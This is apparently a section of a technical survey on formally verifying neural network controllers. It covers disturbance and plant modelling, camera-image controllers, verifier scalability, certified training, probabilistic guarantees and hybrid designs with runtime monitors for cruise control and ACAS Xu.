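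Tools include disturbances as unknown quantities within fixed limits, and the proof must hold for every value. The result can also depend on whether the disturbance may change over time. Suppose the next state is −0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and the system starts at 0. A constant w never moves x more than 0.1 from 0, but a w that switches sign at every step can move it almost 0.2 away. In the competition's unicycle problem, JuliaReach treated the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover disturbances that vary during the run. The difference is probably small there, because the disturbance changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. Without correction, that would shift the vehicle by about 0.005 units in ten seconds, and the goal region is 0.4 units across in its narrower direction. None of the other 11 problems has a disturbance in its equations of motion.

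Physics left out of the vehicle model can matter more. The two-variable cruise-control car reaches its commanded braking instantly, so at 3 metres per second squared it needs only 4.2 metres to bring a closing speed of 5 metres per second to zero. The competition's cruise-control model includes a lag, so the car's acceleration makes only about 63% of a commanded change in the first half second, and the same car needs about 6.3 metres. With the same network and commands, a gap of 5 metres is therefore safe in the first model but ends in a collision in the second.

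Engineers can also replace uncertain constants with ranges. If the braking strength may be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5 metres per second squared, a reachability tool can treat it as a state variable that starts somewhere in that range and never changes. For a barrier function, it is enough to assume the weakest braking. The car above then needs a gap of 5 metres, so the certified region no longer includes the states with gaps between 4.2 and 5 metres.

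A proof that assumes wider ranges covers more real vehicles but is harder to find. In the previous section's example, where the next state is 0.5x + w, the smallest invariant range extends to twice the largest disturbance. If states beyond 0.25 are unsafe, a proof is possible only for disturbances up to 0.125.

Nobody can prove that the ranges assumed in the vehicle model are wide enough. Engineers measure brakes, winds and delays, but a measurement can only show that a range is too narrow. The vehicle therefore still needs testing, even where a proof makes testing the network unnecessary. Zhang and Xu left this step out when they used a second network to model the plant.

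### Which gaps a symbolic layer shares

A rule-based agent avoids most of the arithmetic problem. It works with yes-or-no beliefs, and the model checker runs the agent's actual program, so there are no long sums whose order could matter. Rounding still matters when the beliefs are calculated. The cruise-control agent of Dennis and colleagues relies on an inequality about stopping distances, and near the threshold a rounding error could change "unsafe" to "safe". But the inequality is short enough that an engineer can bound its error by hand and add a margin.

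The symbolic layer has almost all the same gaps in its vehicle model as a verified network. Its stopping-distance inequality assumes a reaction time and a braking strength, so worn brakes invalidate it just as they invalidate a barrier function. The agent can also act on an outdated belief, as a network can act on an outdated measurement. The proof about the agent still holds in these cases, but only because it makes no claim about collisions. To prove that the car never hits anything, the designers of a rule-based system would need the same physical assumptions as the verifier of a network.

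In practice, these assumptions are easier to revise with a symbolic decision layer. If tests show that the brakes are weaker than expected, an engineer can change one number in the inequality, and the model checker's proof about the agent still holds because it doesn't depend on that number. A neural controller needs a new proof for the new range, which can take many hours. If that proof fails, the controller also needs retraining.

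## Controllers that act on camera images

The controllers in the proofs described so far take a few physical quantities as input, such as a gap and a relative speed. A driving policy takes camera images, which makes the specification hard to write. An engineer can express "the gap is under 10 metres" as an inequality on one input, but nobody can list the pixel values that count as "a pedestrian is ahead", because the images that fit this description form a vast, irregular set.

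The difficulty already appears in a much simpler task, steering an aircraft along a runway, which Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. A controller that reads the aircraft's state needs two numbers, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, but theirs reads an 8 by 16 pixel grayscale image, which is 128 numbers. Choosing a sensible range for two state variables is easy, but doing the same for the pixels would mean defining which images look like a runway.

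### Robustness around a single image

Most verification of image networks avoids this problem by starting from one real image. Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A network is locally robust at an image x₀, with radius ε, if it gives the same output for every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x₀ by at most ε. If the output is a number, such as a steering angle, it may change by a small stated amount. The permitted images form a box with one range per pixel, so local robustness is an ordinary input-output property. Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to undermine proofs of this kind.

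Such a proof covers infinitely many images and rules out one kind of failure, in which faint noise or slight tampering changes the decision. It does not cover images outside the box, and a photograph of the same road taken a second later will usually be outside it.

Proving robustness at more images does not fix this, because a useful network cannot be robust at every image. Any image can be changed gradually into any other, so if the decision never changed within a small distance of any image, it would be the same for all images. The decision must change somewhere between an image of a clear road and one with a pedestrian. To specify where, the engineer again needs to know which images show a pedestrian.

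Robustness also doesn't depend on what is in the scene, so if the network overlooks a pedestrian in x₀, the proof shows that it overlooks the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too.

Real changes in a scene rarely cause only small changes in pixel values. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel. If a white line on black asphalt moves sideways by one pixel in the image, some pixels go from 0 to 1. A box around the first image then needs ε = 1 to include the second, and that box contains every possible image.

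However, the vehicle's position and factors such as the light determine which images the controller receives. If a formula gave the image for each combination of these, an engineer could connect it to the controller and get a function from a few numbers to an action, which the closed-loop tools could analyse as before. No such formula exists for a real camera, so researchers either build a substitute for the camera or bound the errors that result from using it.

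### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) in place of the camera. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's two state variables and two extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

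The GAN was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reports that the original colour images had 200 by 360 pixels before they were shrunk to 8 by 16. The GAN's generator was unsuitable for most verifiers, so a simpler ReLU network was trained to copy it. Joining this copy to the controller gave a network with four inputs.

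The team then divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering command over all states in the cell and all latents, and the team used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive cells are near the runway edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. Starting from heading errors under 10 degrees, the computed set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and then stops changing. That region is therefore an invariant set, so the guarantee has no time limit.

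These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image is from the closest image the generator can make for the same state. This exposed a flaw in a second candidate generator, which only produced views from between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have covered only images with no dashes in view. Even the better generator rarely matches a training image exactly, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the simulator images the generator was trained on, let alone images of rain or dusk. The team proposed adding pixel noise around each generated image in future work, which could partly close the gap with the simulator images.

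A harder test is a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a second network chooses the braking from that estimate and the speed, 20 times a second. The starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, are divided into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues modelled the camera with a GAN and left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all 10,000, mainly by combining forward and backward reachability.

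| Camera model | Team | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, with sun height as latent | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The collisions are weak evidence against the controller, because full braking in the benchmark's equations decelerates the car at 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states.

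The complete result in the second row is hard to interpret. The four latents of its GAN, each between −0.01 and 0.01, have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof covers. The GAN also reproduces the scene poorly, with its images scoring 0.449 against simulator frames on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the GAN, because Akinwande and colleagues made those frames themselves and don't know what data its makers trained it on.

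For the third row, the team trained its own camera model, whose only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof with this model therefore covers a condition that an engineer can name. The model's pictures scored 0.823, against 0.489 for the earlier colour GAN. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the team had not yet analysed, and it expects the full grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The team also replaced the benchmark's distance-reading network with one that is easier to verify. It states that no formal guarantee connects its camera model to the camera it replaces, and all its frames come from a simulator.

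Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latents, so that each state produces exactly one image. On four control tasks, the computed range of the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. As a result of the change, however, the proof covers no variation in lighting. Between runs with the generated images and runs with the original camera images, the states differed on average by less than 1% of their range on three tasks and by 4.45% on a braking task. These are averages over 20 starting states, and a proof would need the maximum difference.

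Their training also rewards generated images that make the controller act as it does on real ones. This is sensible because the images affect only the controller. When the team gave this reward a very large weight, the images became 3 to 11 times less accurate, while the controller's actions stayed close to correct. As the team notes, the model then fits the controller rather than the camera, so good agreement with one controller is weak evidence that the model will work with another.

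### A scene that the verifier can render

The accuracy of a learned image generator is hard to establish. Estornell and colleagues instead build the image from parts whose movement they know. For a pair of linked arms, one of their test systems, they divide the image into a background and one piece per arm, and each arm's angle determines how its piece rotates and shifts. Given a range of angles, such as 45 to 50 degrees for the first arm, their method computes upper and lower limits for every pixel as linear formulas in the angle, blends the pieces, and passes the limits to the controller. They prove that the resulting reachable sets contain every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that the scene consists of flat pieces that move in these ways, which is reasonable for a simple simulated drawing but much less so for a street.

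Gaussian splatting can represent a real place as many thousands of soft coloured blobs in three dimensions, which software fits to photographs. To draw an image, a program projects the blobs onto it and blends their colours, nearest first. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute limits on each pixel's colour that hold across a range of camera positions and angles.

Most steps of the drawing program suit the linear bounds that network verifiers use, but sorting the blobs by depth does not. When the camera's position is uncertain, several blobs could be nearest. A tool that counts each of them as nearest adds their colours together and can end up with a white pixel that no camera would record. The team's program, AbstractSplat, replaces the sorting with a comparison of each pair of blobs, which gives the same picture but tighter bounds. In an example with three blobs,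 the upper bound on red fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value in random samples was 0.574.

Results are less favourable for large scenes. The table gives the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour limits, on a scale where 1.73 means the pixel could have any colour. Distances are in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Camera may move by | Image size | Time | Computed range | Range in samples |
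|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 0.1 in every direction | 80 × 80 | 45 minutes | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Real garden | 0.05 in one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 minutes | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Real tree stump | 0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 minutes | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For the garden, the computed range is almost 14 times as wide as the sampled one, so it would give a controller's verifier very little information about the picture. Splitting the camera's range into smaller parts tightens the limits but takes longer. These experiments bound only the images, so a closed-loop proof would still have to propagate the limits through a controller and a plant at each time step.

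The limits are sound for the splat, which models the place as it stood and was lit when someone took the photographs. The method accepts ranges for the blobs as well as for the camera, so an engineer could let an object move, but would have to add any object that was not in the photographs. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses the difference between a splat's picture and a real one with conformal bounds on the colour errors. These bounds hold with a chosen probability for pictures like those used to calibrate them, so a proof built on them would also hold only with that probability.

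### A bound on the perception error

Many vision-based controllers first estimate a physical quantity from the image and then act on the estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than a known amount, another approach is to treat the error as a disturbance and leave images out of the proof.

The car that closes half its gap every second never collides if it measures the gap exactly. If its camera always overestimates the gap by a metre, a gap of 10 metres shrinks to 4.5, 1.75 and 0.375 metres, and in the fourth second the car hits the one in front. A controller that subtracts a metre from its estimate before halving it is safe for any error of up to a metre, because the next gap is then at least half the present one.

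Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for nonlinear systems. For the taxiing aircraft, the safety margin l is its distance from the edge of the runway. They define V(x, t) as the smallest margin that the aircraft will have between time t and the end of the run if it is in state x and the estimation errors are the worst possible at every moment. At the end of the run, V equals l. Working backwards in small steps, V is the smaller of the present margin and the value of V wherever the worst error sends the aircraft next. In continuous time this becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

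min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, where H is the minimum over errors e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)).

Here π is the controller, which acts on the wrong state x + e, and f is the resulting motion. The aircraft stays safe if it starts in any state where V is positive. The program solves the equation numerically on a grid, so the grid's resolution limits the accuracy of the answer.

The team measured the errors of the taxiing network on simulator images and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. With bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the measured errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. At 99.7% the guarantee fails, although it still holds with other steering gains. Each calculation took at most two seconds, partly because the steering rule is a short formula and the calculation leaves out the image network. The network's size therefore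 doesn't affect the calculation time, but the proof also establishes nothing about the network itself.

About three in a thousand measured errors lie outside the proved bound. For a camera that delivers 20 images a second, that would be one every 16 seconds on average. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the theorem no longer applies after it. The share could be larger on real images taken in weather that the test set lacks.

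Lin and colleagues also verified a neural controller for a lunar rover that steers around obstacles in the dark. They assumed that the error in the rover's position estimate grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off. The verifier α,β-CROWN bounded the network's commands for every estimate within that error, and the grid calculation used these bounds to find the possibly unsafe states. On a simplified version with one obstacle, the reachability tool NNV marked a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one found by this method. They used the result to decide when the rover must switch on its lights, so the schedule depends on the assumed rate of error growth.

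Some researchers try to prove the error bound instead of measuring it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) describes a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a certified limit on the error. The method requires a target object of known shape that is fully visible and alone in the scene. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute guaranteed limits on position and orientation from one image of a known target. They tested the method on real and synthetic images. A runway or docking port might be a suitable target, but a pedestrian has no fixed shape and is seldom alone in the scene.

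### The same facts as beliefs

A car that makes decisions with symbolic rules needs a neural network to detect obstacles in its camera images. Verifying that network requires specifying which images contain an obstacle, so the symbolic layer only moves the specification problem to the network that supplies its input.

Moving it there does have a practical benefit, because testers can compare a belief with the truth. They can count how often "obstacle ahead" is wrong, as Lin and colleagues counted the taxiing network's errors. A network that maps pixels straight to a brake command, like the controllers of Geng and colleagues, has no intermediate value to check. But the benefit comes from having an explicit estimate, which doesn't require rules. The taxiing controller, for example, estimates its position and then applies a one-line formula.

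Rules also have no advantage over a neural network when an estimate is slightly wrong, because designers can add a margin for a known error to either kind of controller.

The braking benchmark always has an obstacle ahead, and its proofs cover how well the car judges the distance to it, not whether a car on an open road would notice someone stepping out. A car that misses a pedestrian 15 metres away may estimate 60 metres of free road, and an error bound wide enough to include that mistake would force the car to stand still. Adding a margin would not help the rule-based agent either, because its belief about the pedestrian is false.

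## From small controllers to driving policies

The second premise of the argument for dropping the symbolic layer was that a sound tool can decide the safety property for the full-size network on board. Tools often did this in the 2026 closed-loop competition, but the controllers were small. Akinwande and colleagues, who built CLIPPER, wrote in September 2026 that the best current solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomy applications. How far a driving policy is beyond what these solvers can handle depends less on its number of weights than on five other quantities.

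### What makes a proof expensive

The first is the number of unstable neurons, each of which can double the number of cases. Twenty unstable neurons can produce about a million cases, which would take one second to check at a million cases per second. Fifty could take about 36 years at the same speed. Good bounds usually prune most of the cases, so real runs are much shorter, but this pruning is not guaranteed.

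The next two quantities, the number of inputs and the size of the input set, largely determine the first. Take a node in the first layer whose sum is z₀ at the centre of the input box, and let each input vary by up to ε. The sum then ranges over

z₀ ± ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where the w's are the node's weights and d is the number of inputs that can vary. The node is unstable when the second term is larger than the size of z₀. If the sums at the centre are spread evenly around zero, doubling ε doubles the number of unstable nodes, which squares the worst-case number of cases. Twenty unstable nodes become forty, and a million cases become a trillion. Extra inputs add terms to the bracket. With every weight at 0.1 and ε = 0.1, five inputs move the sum by at most 0.05, while 3,072 inputs (a colour image 32 pixels square) can move it by almost 31. Networks with many inputs tend to have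 smaller weights, so the real growth is less extreme.

More inputs also rule out the easiest remedy, splitting the input region into smaller boxes. Halving each input's range gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2^3,072 boxes, a 925-digit number, for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

The fourth quantity is the number of state variables in the plant, because each added variable multiplies the number of pieces when a tool has to split the set of states. The plant's equations also matter, because a term that couples several variables is harder to bound than a term in one variable. Akinwande and colleagues tried three ways of bounding the motion of the unicycle, whose equations multiply speed by the cosine of the heading. Their own method took 12 seconds to bound the first 15 steps. Two alternatives that broke the product into simpler functions gave sets less than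 a third as large, but took 88 seconds.

The last quantity is the number of control steps. A tool that keeps track of the relations between variables has to trace its bounds for step 50 back through 50 copies of the controller and plant. If it does this at every step, it passes through 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies. For the 500 decisions of the cart-pole problem, the total is 125,250, so a run ten times as long takes about 98 times the work. A car that decides ten times a second makes 9,000 decisions in a quarter of an hour, which means passing through about 40 million copies. Tools avoid much of this work by tracing back only where the quick calculation fails. A proof that uses an invariant set has to check only one step, but it requires finding such a set.

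### Three scales of network

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark networks for verifying a network on its own, without a plant. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It has been in the benchmark set since 2022 and was also the largest network in the 2025 edition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe.

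| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What one property covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop controllers, 2026 | About 68,000 for spacecraft docking | Up to 12 | A box of starting states, followed for 10 to 500 decisions |
| Safety certificates joined to controller and plant | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space, for one step |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range of encounters, for one advisory |
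| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One image, each pixel value changing by 1/255 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | One view, with a tiny camera movement |
| Generator of camera images with a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A small range of distances and image variations |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | One photograph, with some or all pixel values changing |

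The docking figure is the number of weights and constants in the controller's two layers of 256 nodes. None of the controllers Sasaki and colleagues describe has more than a thousand neurons.

The table doesn't contain a driving policy because neither competition's problem set includes one. Some recent driving policies build on vision-language models, which commonly have billions of parameters. One full-HD colour frame contains 1920 × 1080 × 3, or about 6.2 million, values, which is 41 times the input of VGG-16. A car usually has several cameras, though a policy may shrink the frames before passing them to its network. The largest input in the network competition has 1.2 million values, in a Collins Aerospace benchmark that contains six properties and allows an hour for each.

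A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges. Some of the VGG-16 properties let a single pixel value change, which makes the input set a short line. By contrast, the certificates have to hold everywhere a controller may operate, and the networks involved have a few thousand parameters.

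The regions in the image benchmarks are also very small. In MetaRoom, the camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by up to 0.00025 degrees. A car at 30 metres per second covers that distance in a third of a microsecond.

### Why image results do not carry over to the closed loop

Loose bounds matter more in a closed-loop proof than in a proof that a network, even one with millions of weights, labels one image correctly under faint noise. To prove a label, the verifier only needs to show that the correct label's score stays above the others, so if the true lead is 4 and the bounds are loose by 3, the proof still succeeds. A controller's output feeds the plant, so loose bounds on that output enlarge the next set of states. If the bounds on a car's acceleration are too wide by 0.5 metres per second squared in each direction, the computed position is too wide by about 6 metres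 each way after five seconds, even before the larger set of states loosens the next bounds on the network.

The number of proofs is the other obstacle. CROWN-Reach verified the competition's quadrotor by splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces and following each through 50 decisions, which required 51,200 analyses of a network with 192 hidden neurons. The network competition allows up to 100 seconds per property for the image classifiers in its CIFAR-100 set. At that rate, 51,200 analyses would take 59 days. This is a rough upper figure for a network of that class, since a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once and many analyses would finish early. The proof would still cover only five seconds of flight from one modest set of starting states, and the images would need a camera model.

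For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, however, the designers removed images that a basic bound calculation could already verify, to keep the problems hard. A tool's success rate on the remaining images therefore understates its success rate on images picked at random.

### Traffic as a plant

Even if the network is small enough to verify, a proof about driving needs a model of the other road users. In the competition's cruise-control problem, the car in front is given one fixed command, to slow down at 2 metres per second squared. In Bak and Tran's work, the intruder aircraft fly straight. Real drivers choose what to do, partly in response to the automated car. Traffic engineers have formulas for how drivers behave on average, but no formula limits what a particular driver will do next.

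Allowing every driver any movement that physics permits requires no theory of behaviour, but it means no controller can be safe. If the automated car is between a barrier and a neighbouring car 1.5 metres away, the neighbour can make contact in 1.2 seconds by accelerating sideways at 2 metres per second squared. A neighbour that can also brake as hard as the automated car can match any attempt to drop back. A useful theorem therefore has to assume that drivers won't make some of these movements, for instance that they stay in their lane unless there is room. Such limits are partly a judgement about who is to blame for a crash, so two careful teams could choose different ones and prove safety under different assumptions about traffic.

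The number of state variables grows as well. Each vehicle on a flat road needs at least two coordinates, a heading and a speed, so the automated car and ten neighbours have at least 44 variables. Splitting each variable's range in half once divides the state space into about 18 trillion pieces. Shen and Chou's six quadrotors had 72 variables, which suggests that a large state is manageable for a couple of seconds if the equations are known and the starting set is small. On a road, the equations are unknown and the number of vehicles changes during the trip.

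Researchers could train a network to predict traffic and verify the policy against it. One of the competition's stability benchmarks takes this approach with a quadrotor, replacing its equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that the verifier only has to bound neural networks. The quadrotor's designers can check that network against the known equations for any input, but a traffic predictor can only be checked against recorded traffic.

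### Networks from the driving task

Several proofs and benchmarks cover parts of driving. Prebet and colleagues verified a highway car that follows another along one straight lane, and the braking studies in the previous section verified a car that approaches a stationary obstacle in simulated images. The 2026 network competition added a cruise-control benchmark with one network and 50 properties. These properties exist only in version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which can express nonlinear conditions. This removes an obstacle described in earlier sections, that earlier versions could not express the squared speed in a braking distance.

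The traffic-sign benchmark is closer to a camera-based car. Its three networks restrict some or all of their weights and outputs to −1 and 1, which saves memory on a small onboard computer. Each of its 45 properties is that the label of one photograph of a German sign stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to a set limit, between 1 and 15 (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255), so a proof would cover only that photograph. The most accurate network labels 96% of German test signs correctly, but 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the designers kept only the kinds of sign that the datasets share. That drop comes from ordinary differences between roads, which none of the properties cover.

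Another benchmark uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them. The designers replaced its main part with a much smaller one and feed it 52×52-pixel images. The property holds if, under any permitted noise, at least one box still identifies with enough confidence the object detected in the original image. It does not cover objects the detector missed without noise, which are the dangerous cases when the object is a pedestrian.

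### Training networks so that proofs succeed

If ordinary networks are too hard to verify, developers can train ones that are easier to verify. Certified training, which researchers also use for stability certificates, tends to produce networks with tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with current methods of this kind, on CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The α,β-CROWN verifier was limited to 1,000 seconds per test image.

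| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
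| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained to be robust to changes of 8/255, which are still faint to the eye, reach only about 57%, and their robustness can be proven for about a third of the images. At 2/255, the wide network was slightly more accurate than the smaller one, but verification left more than twice as many images undecided and proved fewer robust. Across the six networks, the undecided images alone took almost 35 days of computing. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, argues that better training is of limited practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in reasonable time.

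Training a network to be easier to verify seems to sacrifice less when the controller has few inputs. The competition's set-trained navigation controller was far faster to verify than the ordinarily trained version, and Shen and Chou's penalty for large reachable sets reduced tracking accuracy only a little. Both controllers took measured states as inputs. The accuracy figures for images concern classification, so they don't translate directly into driving quality, but they suggest that the same training might degrade a policy that takes images as input.

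### Smaller copies of a large policy

Developers can also distil a policy by training a small network to imitate a large controller, then verify and deploy the small network. This is already common practice in the closed-loop competition. The unicycle's 500-neuron network imitates a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the attitude controller imitates a known formula. The airplane and double-pendulum networks also learned by imitation, and the tools found that the airplane's network and one of the pendulum's violate their requirements. A copy can inherit its teacher's faults or add its own, so the copy itself has to be verified. The best-known example of such copies is the ACAS Xu networks, which are compressed versions of a table.

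Distilling a camera-based policy reduces the number of weights, but the copy still takes every pixel as input. If the copy takes a list of detected objects instead, it becomes small enough for existing verification tools, but the car's safety then depends on the network that produces the list.

A more careful version keeps the original network on board and uses the simple copy only in the proof. The LinearizeNN benchmark asks for the missing link. Its designers approximated the image-based taxiing controller by a set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. For each region the verifier has to prove that

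Ax + b + l ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + u,

where x is the input, A and b define the linear formula, and l and u are the permitted errors. If every check succeeds, a closed-loop tool can analyse the formulas with the errors added as a disturbance, and the result holds for the real network. The network there has about 203,000 parameters and four inputs, since a camera model is joined to the front of it. The benchmark has 60 such checks with an average limit of 15 minutes each. The new VNN-LIB format also allows one property to refer to several networks, so an engineer can ask directly whether a compressed copy ever strays too far from the original. Both checks become hard again as the inputs multiply.

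### Faster machines and better tools

Graphics processors have made verifiers much faster, and further gains are likely. But in the worst case, verification time doubles with each unstable neuron, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more of them in the same time. Memory also sets a limit. At four bytes per weight, a network with ten billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds, and the largest graphics processor available in the competition has 24 gigabytes.

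Better software is the more promising source of speed, since a tool that prunes earlier removes unstable neurons from the exponent. Verifiers are also becoming quicker to write. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, but second place went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues describe it as combining most of the known techniques with a GPU-based branch and bound that may be new. A team that needed a verifier for an unusual network could now plausibly build one. Independently checkable proofs therefore become more important, because fewer people will have read each tool's code.

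### "Never" and "at most with probability p"

The remaining reply is to accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and its Python successor n2v, offer conformal prediction for networks that are too large for their sound methods. The user runs the network on, say, 999 random inputs and records how far each output lies from a predicted value. If another input comes from the same source, there is at least a 999 in 1,000 chance that its output lies no further from the predicted value than the largest recorded distance. The method only requires running the network, so the number of weights hardly matters.

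The same holds for testing a whole policy in simulation. If n independent trips all end without a collision, then with 95% confidence the probability of a collision per trip is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trips, that bound is about 0.1%.

A proof that the car never collides covers every starting state in the set, including those that occur once in a billion trips. A 0.1% bound on the chance of a collision per trip allows the car to collide every time it starts from certain states, as long as those states are rare enough. Some of the ACAS Xu collisions were rare enough for random testing to miss. The risk also accumulates, so a car that makes two trips a day at exactly 0.1% per trip has about an even chance of a collision within a year.

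The acceptable probability of a fatal crash is very small. On US roads there is roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a policy does at least that well, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and the count would start again after any significant change to the network. Simulation supplies miles faster, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator's traffic.

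A probability also depends on the source of the cases it is measured on, so the missing model of traffic is still a problem, though in a different form. The engineer no longer has to specify what other drivers can do, and can instead sample what they actually do from recorded driving. But those recordings show how people reacted to the cars that made them. Drivers will react differently to a new policy that merges more boldly, and the measured probability doesn't account for those reactions.

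## Combining network verification with explicit rules

Several designs verify the network and also keep explicit rules. They differ in which component the safety proof depends on and in what they record about each decision. The second difference matters because the fourth premise of the argument for dropping the symbolic layer is that nobody needs a record of the controller's reasons beyond the proof.

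### A network with the table behind it

The ACAS Xu networks sometimes disagree with the lookup table they were trained to replace. Damour and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose using the networks only where a verifier has shown that they agree with the table, and keeping the table's entries everywhere else.

The table's grid lines divide the inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier determines which advisories the network could give inside it and checks that each one appears in the table at one of the box's corners. DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete bound-propagation tool, runs first, and the complete verifiers Reluplex and Planet then check the boxes it leaves undecided. The system stores every box that fails the check, along with its table entries. In flight, a small module checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does,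 the table supplies the advisory; otherwise, the network does.

Damour and colleagues tried this for two aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which gives 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and the complete tools took another 48 to 63 hours. The original networks needed 974 kilobytes to store their failed boxes, which at 24 bytes per box is about 40,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. Newly trained networks of the same shape needed 4.1 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes. The team deliberately let the new networks overfit because the aim was to copy a known table, not to generalise from it.

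The proof consists of the verifier's result for the boxes that passed. It shows that the network agrees with the table in those boxes, but not that collisions are avoided, so any fault in the table carries over to the controller. Damour and colleagues accept this because the table is part of the ACAS Xu standard, whereas the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked have no explicit link to the standard.

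Their choice of speeds is harder to accept. They argue that it is mostly the worst case, since slower aircraft get similar advice. But two of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved an ownship flying at 114 or 140 feet per second. Covering every combination of speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and at least eight months of computing at the same rate.

### A monitor and a fallback

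The hybrid ACAS Xu system determines in advance where to rely on the network, while a runtime monitor checks each action during operation.

The cruise-control car illustrates the proof. Its barrier function was h = p − c²/6, where p is the gap, c is the closing speed and the brakes can deliver 3 metres per second squared. Suppose the network issues a command every half second. For each command, the monitor computes the lowest value h would reach over the next half second if the car obeyed it. If that value is negative, the monitor discards the command and brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, which keeps h constant until the car stops closing the gap.

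Suppose the car is closing on the one in front at 5 metres per second and the network wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. From a gap of 10 metres, the car would be 7.25 metres away half a second later and closing at 6 metres per second, so h would be 1.25 and the monitor allows the command. From a gap of 8 metres, h would fall to −0.75, so the monitor brakes instead. In both cases h stays at zero or above until the next decision, so by induction the car never hits the one in front, provided the front car holds its speed.

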